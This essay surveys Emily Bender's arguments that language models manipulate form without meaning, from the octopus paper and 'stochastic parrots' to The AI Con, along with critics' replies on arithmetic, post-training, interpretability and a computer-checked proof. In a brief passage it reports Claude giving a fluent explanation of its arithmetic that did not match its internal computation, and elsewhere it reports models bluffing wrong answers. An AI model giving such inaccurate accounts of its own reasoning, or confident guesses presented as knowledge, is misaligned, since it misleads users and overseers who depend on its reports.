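# Criticisms of Emily M. Bender's views on AI, and Bender's replies

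## What does Bender claim about language models and AI?

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington who builds computational grammars for many languages. Since 2016 she has also worked on how language technology affects society, and she is now among the best-known critics of the companies that sell it.

Bender's claims are mainly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train an LLM on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions. Bender holds that such a system produces text without understanding it, that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term, and that talk of machines matching the human intellect distracts from present harms. Many machine learning and AI safety researchers disagree, as do some journalists. Much of the dispute is about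 the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender and her co-authors published in 2021 and which other people now use for claims that she and her co-authors did not make.

### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender's theoretical argument dates from 2020, a year before the "stochastic parrots" paper. Researchers had begun to write that language models such as Google's BERT "understand" language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, objected that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn ..." (Bender and Koller, 2020). The claim is a priori because it rests on what the words mean and what the training data contains, not on test scores.

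Bender's argument depends mostly on how she defines form, meaning and understanding. Her course slides, *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, give the definitions. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, pixels, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things speakers intend to convey, then meaning is M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression to an intent. Understanding is recovering i, given e and a context.

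Bender and Koller use a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, for the standing meaning that an expression has by convention. This meaning is easy to confuse with what a speaker intends to convey. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) gave the example of someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person answers yes. The first says, "So you do think I should take it," and the second can fairly reply that they said no such thing. Both know what "yes" means, but working out what the speaker intended to convey by it also requires knowledge of the speaker and the situation.

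Bender and Koller argue that a language model's training text contains expressions (e) but not the communicative intents (i) paired with them. A model trained only on that text has no evidence about the intents, and more text only adds more expressions. They compare this to training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and then asking it for the result of running a program. They agree that this test would be unfair, because the data never included what a computer is supposed to do with the code.

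Bender and Koller argue that children are not a counterexample to their claim, because children don't learn a language just from hearing it. Studies going back to the 1970s found that exposure through television or radio is not enough. Later studies found that children build vocabulary faster when they and a caregiver attend to the same thing and both know they are doing so.

The octopus story illustrates the same argument. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk through a telegraph cable on the sea floor. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and after enough listening it can predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

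O handles small talk well. When A mentions a pretty sunset, O replies that it brings lava lamps to mind. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O doesn't know what a coconut is, so it can't try the device or suggest improvements. It instead repeats something B used to say, "Cool idea! Great job!", and A may be satisfied with that. Later, a bear appears, and A, who has only a stick, begs for advice that O can't give. Bender and Koller took the replies for the bear scene from a demonstration of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which answered the cry for help with "The bear is chasing me!"

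The catapult example is closer to Bender and Koller's point than the more memorable bear example. With the bear, O visibly fails, but a better predictor might not. One of Bender's own students observed in a reading question that GPT-4 handles the bear far more sensibly. With the catapult, O's reply passes, but on Bender and Koller's account the exchange made sense only because A, an active human listener, made sense of it. A critic who shows that a new model gives good advice about bears has answered the story's prediction about behavior, but still has to address Bender and Koller's definitions.

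The conclusion is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The slides call large language models "undoubtedly useful" and cite evidence that they learn something like grammatical structure. The argument covers only systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller recommended building datasets that tie language to the world or to interaction, because the argument would not apply to a model trained on them.

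### The 2021 paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked a more practical question: how big is too big? They presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in March 2021, about twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They were writing about BERT, GPT-3 (with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network) and Google's Switch-C (with about 1.6 trillion).

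"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a survey and position paper with no new experiments, and most people heard of it through the news. Bender says it began as a private Twitter conversation with Timnit Gebru, then a researcher at Google, and that five others joined, four of them from Google. Google cleared the paper for submission, then in late November 2020 asked Gebru to retract it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru objected, and Google fired her on December 2. It fired Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, the following February. The published paper lists four authors, with Mitchell appearing as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

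"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly about the resources language models use and the data they are trained on, starting with their effect on the environment. It cites an estimate that training one BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across America, and another that training a translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with roughly five tonnes a year for an average person. The larger figure includes an automated search through many designs, so it doesn't represent an ordinary training run. The paper objects just as much that people in the Maldives or Sudan bear the climate risk while the models mostly serve English speakers.

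In a section headed "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity", *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* criticizes the enormous web scrapes used to train language models. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The makers of another large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and so probably threw out a good deal of writing by gay and transgender people. Models trained on such text reproduce its stereotypes. Nobody can fully check what is in these collections because their contents haven't been documented. The paper proposes that a project collect only as much data as it can afford to document.

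The last danger is that people interpret machine-generated text as they do any other language, by imagining who produced it and why, even though nobody wrote it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent and showed no sign of a mistake.

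"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how they combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper also says that generated text has no grounding in communicative intent, in "any model of the world", or in any model of the reader's state of mind, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

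That sentence makes several claims, and the reason given supports some better than others. If the training never involved a listener, it is fair to doubt that the text expresses an intention to communicate with one. Whether a system that predicts text has built an internal representation of the world outside the text is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by looking inside the system. Critics who say that newer models have refuted the parrot description rely heavily on the phrase "any model of the world".

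"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" acknowledges that BERT and its successors were setting records on benchmarks for language understanding. It argues that the models were passing for the wrong reasons, citing studies in which scores fell once researchers removed accidental cues from the questions. It warns that a field chasing those scores might be "led down the garden path".

### "AI", AGI and *The AI Con*

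Bender's later work covers more than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia article whose preprint is dated January 14, she declines to define the term and writes that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her view, it was marketing from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, where it grouped a mixed set of problems and kept their work separate from the rival field of cybernetics.

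The label "AI" now covers software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess, transcribes speech, recommends films, matches photographs of faces, and supposedly identifies criminals from their portraits. Bender argues that the shared name makes these look like one flexible thing that learns, when "they are all purpose-built". That is true of the chess program and the protein model, but it fits LLMs less well, since people use a single LLM to translate, summarize and write code. The 2021 paper itself noted how little extra training such models needed to take on new tasks.

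In the February 2026 lecture, Bender gave a practical reason for caring about the name "AI". Protein models have proved useful to biologists, and sharing a name with them makes chatbots harder to attack wholeheartedly. In the lecture, she uses "AI" only for the products sold under that name and for the ideology that automating "intelligence" is possible and valuable. Bender and Inie (2026) apply the same thinking to everyday wording in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They advise describing a system by what people build and use it for, and attributing agency to the people.

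In the encyclopedia article, Bender keeps to her 2020 position on the models themselves. She compares today's chatbots to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning statements into questions. Its users confided in it anyway. She grants that LLMs are more complex, but writes that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". When others report that a model reasons, she suggests that testers may be reading reasoning into a system that outputs likely next words.

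Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed definition. Bender considers it neither a worthwhile goal nor a feasible one. She argues that developers have treated very large datasets and collections of tests as stand-ins for generality, and that success on them does not establish it. Her other objections are moral and political. She argues that for a machine to learn from data as broadly as a person learns, all human experience would have to become data, and she traces the exploitation of data workers and much junk science to that demand. She also follows Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres in linking the goal to a tradition of ranking people by intelligence, with roots in eugenics. Someone could accept this history and still think AGI feasible. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) presents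 the case against AGI to a general audience.

*The AI Con* (2025), which Bender wrote with Alex Hanna, a sociologist formerly on Google's Ethical AI team, grew out of their podcast. The podcast began when they went online to mock a Google researcher's hour-long blog post and found that one session wasn't enough. They want to make the public and decision-makers "resistant to hype". The book's tone is combative. For example, the jacket's answer to whether computers are about to become better than humans at everything is "definitely not".

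The first chapter opens in late 2023, at a forum where Senator Chuck Schumer asked guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy and turn to Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters because a face-matching system had picked his driver's license photo out of 49 million. Three years later, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours because of another false match. Later chapters cover work, medicine, art, journalism and science. Critics argue that this emphasis leaves society unprepared for more capable systems. Bender has not moved toward the critics' position. In August 2026, Bender (2026) promoted a newsletter piece on leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for "firm 'AI' resistance".

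### What the parrot phrase covers

In a May 2026 post titled "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", Bender explains that she and her co-authors coined the phrase to describe language models, not "AI". A protein model or a chess engine is therefore not a counterexample, and people who call all of AI a stochastic parrot are not repeating her claim.

Bender also objects to the word "just" in "just a parrot". Saying that a model is just a parrot, or that it is no longer one, assumes a scale on which models can rank higher or lower, and she rejects that scale. Elsewhere, she also refuses to treat intelligence as a single quantity, in people or in machines. Many of her critics ask how far up the scale models have moved, a question whose premise she doesn't accept.

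Bender writes that she is criticizing what people do with language models. The 2021 paper mostly fits that description, since it discusses energy use, undocumented data and misled readers. But its denial of "any model of the world" is a claim about the systems themselves, and whether it is true depends on how they work.

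## Have newer models refuted the stochastic parrot description?

Arguments about the phrase "stochastic parrot" often mix up how language models work, whether they understand, and what they will be able to do. If someone predicts that models won't be able to do a task, a new model can refute the prediction by doing it. Claims about how models work need evidence about their training and internal workings, and an impressive result only makes some explanations less plausible. Whether models understand depends on the definition of understanding. Under Bender and Koller's definition, a system trained only on text can't understand, however well it performs.

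Bender and Koller mostly argued about understanding, but they also made predictions. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and in an appendix they gave an example of a problem they said such a system couldn't solve.

### The bear and the sum

In December 2019, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 in the role of their octopus. They typed prompts into a public demo of the model's 774-million-parameter version and printed the first five completions. In one prompt, a character called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and that he has only some sticks. A survivalist starts to reply, "Here's what you can do."

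In one GPT-2 completion, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. In others, he told Robinson to strap the sticks to his chest or place them over his head, which would stop his heart. Another completion offered the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and then turned into a news report about wildlife officers. When Bender and Koller replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was "Just hug it and die."

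GPT-2 continued the arithmetic prompt "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with a scene of fan fiction that contained no answer. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

That prediction was wrong, and the evidence against it came out several weeks before they presented the paper in July 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, which had then learned only to predict text. With some worked examples in the prompt, it got all the two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. The researchers also searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorized most of the answers.

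Worked examples are just more text, and reading them didn't change GPT-3's parameters. This weighs against the objection that they give the model something beyond form, though Bender and Koller allowed for a version of it. They thought that declaring a cue such as "tl;dr" to stand for "summarize" might count as an extra signal.

The failed prediction matters beyond the appendix because Bender and Koller had described arithmetic as an external world that language has to connect to. Either a model can learn something about that world from text, or adding numbers doesn't require meaning. Similarly, they wrote that if models trained on separate French and English texts, with no translations, matched the best translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

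Later models also do better with emergencies and everyday situations. In 2020, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* retried a set of prompts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failures, and GPT-3 handled all of them well. Current chatbots also easily handle Bender and Koller's own prompts about the bear and the sum of three plus five. The sum is the better test because it has only one correct answer, whereas the web is full of advice about bears and a frightened reader may be generous about what counts as helpful.

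Bender replies that companies now combine language models with other components, such as calculators, so a product's correct arithmetic may not come from the language model. This is a good reason to ask what a company tested, but it doesn't make the 2020 prediction correct, because GPT-3 had no calculator.

### Does "parrot" fit only the base model?

Kelsey Piper argues in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that "stochastic parrot" described base models, which only continue text, but doesn't describe the chatbots people use now. Piper installed the GPT-2 base model on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the phrase as if it came from the middle of a sentence in a history book, with made-up facts about a president who resigned under fire. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 continued that text too,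 writing about a Mrs. Taylor and her old documents. A current chatbot treats the same words as a request and writes a poem.

Piper is responding directly to Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that LLMs "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Bender lists Harper's article in *Media* among the pieces that interview or quote her. Harper also described LLMs as making statistically informed guesses about the next word, which Piper says is false of systems like ChatGPT.

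The description is still partly true of newer models. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. Software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This random draw is the "stochastic" part, and post-training doesn't remove it.

Post-training changes what makes a token probable. A base model learns by making the real next token in its training text as probable as possible, which means minimizing −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, a person or a program scores it, and training raises the average score. A token can then become likely because it tends to lead to a correct program or a satisfied user, even if it was rare in the original text. The model still predicts the likely next word, but "likely" no longer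 means likely to have been written next by people on the internet.

*In defense of stochastic parrots* (February 2026) defends the description by pointing to what hasn't changed in newer models. Its author argues that "stochastic" is a nearly perfect word for how LLMs are trained and used, and that "parroting" fits because no conscious creature is behind the text. The essay also grants that parrots can be useful, and says that critics who deny this are wrong. Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell objected to the essay because it called them AI skeptics and implied that they had meant the phrase as an insult.

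Piper's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because GPT-2, a small model from 2019, also differs from a current chatbot in size and age. Piper admits that GPT-2 is a weak text predictor but still credits almost all of the intelligent behavior to post-training. Yet GPT-3 could do arithmetic as a base model. One reader of Piper's article objected that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions, and that nearly all the information in an LLM comes from the base model. The reader is right that much of the ability is there before post-training, which makes it harder to call even a large base model a parrot if the word means mere repetition.

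Bender replies that the phrase never meant that models can only repeat their training text. "Stochastic" already allows for new combinations, so a sentence that nobody has written before isn't a counterexample. This answers critics who point to a novel poem, but it is less effective against those who point to a model whose new combinations are reliably correct, because it doesn't explain what makes the model's probabilities so good.

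The training itself raises a more serious problem for Bender. Bender and Koller said their argument didn't apply to a system trained on reading comprehension questions with labeled answers. They also agreed that a learner has "partial grounding in addition to the form" if it finds the tests in programmers' code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and its developers have equipped it to interpret them. Developers now train coding models by running the programs the models write and rewarding those that pass tests. So by Bender and Koller's own account, this training supplies part of the missing link between programs and what they do.

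Current chatbots don't refute the 2020 argument, but it doesn't cover them either. Bender still describes LLMs as machines for generating synthetic media and holds that they only manipulate linguistic form. That may be true of some of what they do, but the claim needs a further argument that post-training adds little.

Images raise the same problem. In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model learns from English text and a large set of unlabeled photographs. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller considered this test unfair because nothing in the training links the word "dog" to pictures of dogs. Developers now provide that link by training models on images paired with text, and Bender accepts that these models may understand in an "extremely thin" sense. This concession is significant because the leading chatbots accept pictures.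 In Piper's example, Claude finds a screenshot of a crashed video game, reads the error message and repairs the code.

### Bender against Bubeck

In March 2025 Bender debated these questions with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who led the 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender repeated that it is readers who make sense of a chatbot's text. She called machine understanding an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and said the data needed to check it must not be hidden. A plausible response to a text prompt may look like reasoning, but in her view it only tests how closely the system models its training data.

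Bubeck described how fast models had moved from high school mathematics toward problems that no person can solve alone. But he said that benchmark scores don't show understanding, and that one has to talk to a system and probe how deep it can go. He said understanding is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people might do better to ask whether a chatbot helped them understand something. He also called understanding a continuum, with LLMs as both parrot and spark.

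Bender is more convincing than Bubeck on one point. A chatbot, like a textbook, can help someone understand a subject without understanding it itself, so Bubeck's substitute question doesn't answer the original one. Her point about hidden data is also strong against any benchmark whose questions might have leaked into the training text. It is weaker as a general explanation, because saying that a system models its training data doesn't settle what it has to learn to do that well. For some tasks, this might include facts about the world that the text describes.

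Bubeck also predicted that LLMs might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but that people wouldn't accept the breakthroughs until they fully understood them. LLMs did make such breakthroughs within two years.

### A proof checked by a computer

Mathematics is a useful test in this dispute because answers can be checked without relying on a sympathetic reader. The HLF Foundation's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* uses mathematical results to argue that "stochastic parrot" no longer describes the models. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result. In 2025 models from Google and OpenAI solved five, reaching gold-medal level.

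On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

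This answers several of Bender's points. Lean doesn't fill gaps as the friendly listener in the octopus story does, and one invalid step would have made the proof fail. The model also couldn't have copied the proof from its training data, since nobody had one. The result went against the second half of Bubeck's prediction too, at least for correctness, because no person could have read 17 million lines in a day.

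Bender also says that companies announce every new model the same way, admitting that the last one had limits but claiming that this one is different. That is a fair description of the industry and a good reason to distrust launch events. But a company's habit of exaggerating doesn't settle whether a particular result is real, and people outside the company checked this one.

The proof still doesn't show that Claude understands the primes in Bender and Koller's sense. A defender of Bender could say that a formal proof is pure form, since Lean accepts or rejects it using only rules about symbols. Alpöge also guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). But the proof does rule out any prediction that a system of this kind must stay at the level of plausible-sounding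 text. "Haphazardly stitching together" is also a poor description of how to produce a 17-million-line proof that Lean accepts.

### Is there a model of the world inside?

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) denied that generated text is grounded in "any model of the world". Researchers can test a version of this claim by looking for representations of the world inside a language model and changing them to see whether the output changes.

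In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Using a simplified copy of the network, they traced which features (patterns of activity that respond to a recognizable concept) led to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, and these combined with features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

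They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and the network combined them to get 95 without a calculator. Yet when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it produced an explanation based on carrying the one, as schools teach it. That explanation was fluent and familiar but didn't match what the network had done, which is close to what Bender warns readers about.

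The Dallas result contradicts a strict reading of the 2021 denial, because the model's answer depended on a stored fact about where a city is. It doesn't show that the model has a complete or consistent picture of the world. The researchers also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

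Other evidence favors Bender. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan trained a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, and looked for formulas that matched its answers. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have applied it here, but this one didn't, and the formulas made no physical sense. It behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for each task. This was a small model trained on numbers, not a chatbot, but it shows that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. Neither a good score nor the word "parrot" can settle whether a given LLM has a world model, which has to be investigated one subject at a time.

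Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer who sympathizes with Bender, reads the sentence more narrowly. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) suggests that the text may be grounded in a model of the system's own closed world, which is built from how people write and differs from the current state of our world. A chatbot that looks up a timetable can tell you whether your train has left, but on this reading it is still only responding to more text. This reading makes the denial easier to defend, but it requires dropping the word "any". Salvaggio has the most trouble with the paper's other denial, that the text is not grounded in a model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

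### When models don't know

Bender's practical warning is that readers can't tell from a text's fluency whether any knowledge or understanding lies behind it. The behavior of strong models still supports this warning. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

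Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). It had earlier reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). These aren't overall error rates, because a model that answered almost every question correctly could still score badly by giving wrong answers to the few left instead of declining to answer them.

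Astra was the second-best model in the firm's overall ranking, so a highly capable model can still bluff often. But the low figures are evidence against the idea that all language models must bluff. If one model declines 96% of the time when it lacks the right answer, it has some usable signal about the limits of what it knows, and developers can train a system to act on that signal. Bender's warning still holds for someone reading a single answer, because a guess and a known fact can look the same.

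### Agents and "flocks"

In 2026 Salvaggio stopped using the parrot phrase for agents, systems in which LLMs carry out tasks over many steps and often direct other copies of themselves. Salvaggio had called these systems "stochastic flocks". Salvaggio explains in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that people often stop listening once they hear "stochastic parrots". Salvaggio adds that an article by Mitchell, whose title says that AI is not a stochastic parrot, had also raised doubts about extending the metaphor.

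Bender replied that the hostility to this particular metaphor is "not unrelated to misogyny", and Salvaggio agreed. She also objected to the opening sentence of Salvaggio's earlier essay on flocks, which said that AI technology is advancing. She asked which systems this meant, how anyone could measure "advancing" given the state of evaluations, and what Salvaggio thought the systems could do that she and her co-authors had denied.

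The question about evaluations is reasonable for many benchmarks, but it is hard to apply to a proof that a computer has checked. Salvaggio answered that the systems generate text, code or images that sometimes give people what they asked for, often with hidden problems, including faulty software, errors that compound from one agent to the next, and nobody clearly accountable for the result. Salvaggio argues that serious criticism of LLMs never depended on their being useless.

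## Is the position unfalsifiable, or a dispute about words?

A computer-checked proof counts against some descriptions of language models, but not against Bender and Koller's main conclusion. The writer Dan Kagan-Kans considers that a weakness. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in early 2026, Kagan-Kans objects to the words "in principle" in their claim that language modeling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Kagan-Kans argues that if no improvement in the models could ever change the claim, it is "more a philosophical definition than an empirical description".

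Bender replied in her May 2026 post that "stochastic parrot" is a description, so it makes no sense to call it disproved or unfalsifiable, and that the octopus case is an argument.

Bender is right that an argument doesn't have to make predictions. No experiment could overturn Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and nobody considers that a flaw. But an argument can still fail through a false premise or a bad inference, and a description can be inaccurate. The 2021 passage denied that generated text is grounded in "any model of the world", a factual claim that researchers have since partly tested. Bender can reject the word "falsify", but she still has to defend her premises and the accuracy of her description.

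Kagan-Kans also slightly misreads the claim as saying that LLMs can't connect words to things because they have no bodies. Bender and Koller were writing about training data, so their claim applies to a system however well it performs, but may not apply to one trained differently.

The 2020 paper's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" is close to untestable. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, pointed out that this is a weak claim about behavior, since it means only that some such test exists. A model that passed a thousand tests could still fail the next one. In a chat about the paper at its conference, Koller said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the learner, without saying when. Bender replied in the same chat that the point wasn't really whether the octopus could fool anyone, but what was missing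 from its input.

Michael gives an example in which it was right to doubt a test that systems had passed. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern what it would mean if a statistical system passed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles that she had helped propose as a test of common sense. She replied, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". By 2020 systems were scoring above 90%, and researchers had found accidental cues that made the puzzles easier than intended. Michael warns, though, that anyone who always answers this way lets no evidence count against their view. Bender and Koller did not always answer this way, since they made a prediction about arithmetic that was specific enough to be wrong.

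*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* makes the related complaint that people who lose on one version of the parrot argument can switch to another, perhaps unintentionally, without acknowledging it. One version treats an LLM as a high-order Markov chain, a system of statistical transitions between tokens with no meaningful internal states. That description was accurate for the language models of about 2010. The complaint fits the public debate better than it fits Bender, whose 2020 claim has stayed the same. But she makes both an a priori claim about learning and a factual claim about grounding, and defending the first does not support the second.

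### Does meaning need anything outside language?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus argument's premise that meaning connects language to something outside it. They read Bender and Koller as saying that words get their meaning from reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out, and they offer counterexamples. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or be a scent that ants put on their mail. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps, so the set of stamps can't fix the word's meaning. Instead, people know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

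On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill's example from physics is f = m·a. Most people can't say what force and mass ultimately are, but the equation still means something to them because it relates the three terms. Text can teach such relations because people's concepts shaped the text, much as someone can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of color, such as which colors lie close together. They conclude that nobody can tell from a system's training data what it means, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

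Several of these examples don't count against Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which is about what speakers intend to convey. Their paper allows intents about abstract worlds, or about "a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind", so talk of a perpetual motion machine fits the definition. The objection is stronger against their account of standing meaning, the part of meaning that stays the same across contexts. They require standing meaning to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence against a model of the world. For a word like "justice", relations to other concepts may supply most of its standing meaning.

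Bender and Koller had answered a similar objection in advance. They argued that a relation between form and some deeper structure of language can't be meaning, because it leaves out what language is for. They also wrote that a network's internal representations lack interpretations and aren't enough to build a coconut catapult correctly. The two sides disagree about whether a rich enough set of internal relations is already meaning or only more form. Piantadosi and Hill say that Bender and Koller assume their answer without demonstrating it, and Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, accuses them of begging the question. That criticism is fair, but Piantadosi and Hill's own case also depends on their theory of concepts. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like.

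Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, goes further. According to *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) profile of Bender in *New York* magazine, he considers the need for referents a narrow, twentieth-century position and would describe a word's meaning by the contexts in which it appears. Asked to define meaning, Manning said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult." Bender and Koller also address this view in their paper, arguing that when philosophers say meaning is use, they mean people using language to convey things to each other, and that the distribution of words in a collection of text is only a trace of that use.

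Another objection is that words do refer to things, but each speaker doesn't have to make the connection personally. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without having perceived them, because they belong to a community that has long used the names. A model trained on that community's writing might be able to refer to them too. The octopus is a hard case for this view, since it reads everything A and B write but isn't part of their community. Mandelkern and Linzen need to explain why training on people's text is more like taking part in their conversations than intercepting them.

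In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

### How much can text reveal?

Michael accepts for the sake of argument that meaning lies outside language, and asks how much of it a clever learner could still work out. Suppose the octopus learns from the cable where every color word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, without knowing what "light" or "warm" look like. It then swims ashore, where A shows it examples of what the scale words describe. It can now pick out lavender, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word partly underwater and partly on land.

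Bender granted something like this in the conference chat. She wrote that language has a great deal of structure, and that a learner who gets "a toe hold somewhere" can combine it with that structure "to get a long ways". If so, the conclusion has to be weaker. Form alone may leave out some necessary part of meaning, but a learner could still do most of the learning from form. Michael adds that it isn't clear Bender would go this far.

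The missing part might also be very small. Michael returns to the tests in programmers' code, such as `assertEquals(f(x), 8)`. A model continuing the text after `assertEquals(f(x),` has to work out or guess the value of f(x). Bender and Koller counted such tests as partial grounding that a learner needs its developers' help to use. Michael doubts that it needs much help, since the tests come up in the course of predicting the next token.

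In later slides for a medical audience, Bender makes the same argument with a different example: how someone might learn Thai from Thai books. One could look for an obvious translation of a familiar book, but she concludes that only strategies that "bring in external information" work.

The charge of unfalsifiability is strongest here. If every clue that helps a learner counts as outside information, nobody can ever produce a counterexample. But then the claim would no longer apply to LLMs, because hardly any real collection of text consists of form alone. People fill their writing with tests, definitions, translations and true statements about the world.

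Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, replaced the thought experiment with mathematics. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ. Their learner can put questions to an oracle that never lies:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner can use the oracle to check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but not to find out what that value is. The oracle is an idealized version of the tests in programmers' code. The learner succeeds if it can turn each expression into a representation that lets a second program always determine, without the oracle, whether two expressions are equal in a given context.

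This is possible in some languages. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple sums, the learner can take an expression, go through all possible strings in a fixed order, and record the position of the first one the oracle matches to it, so "2+6" and "8" get the same number.

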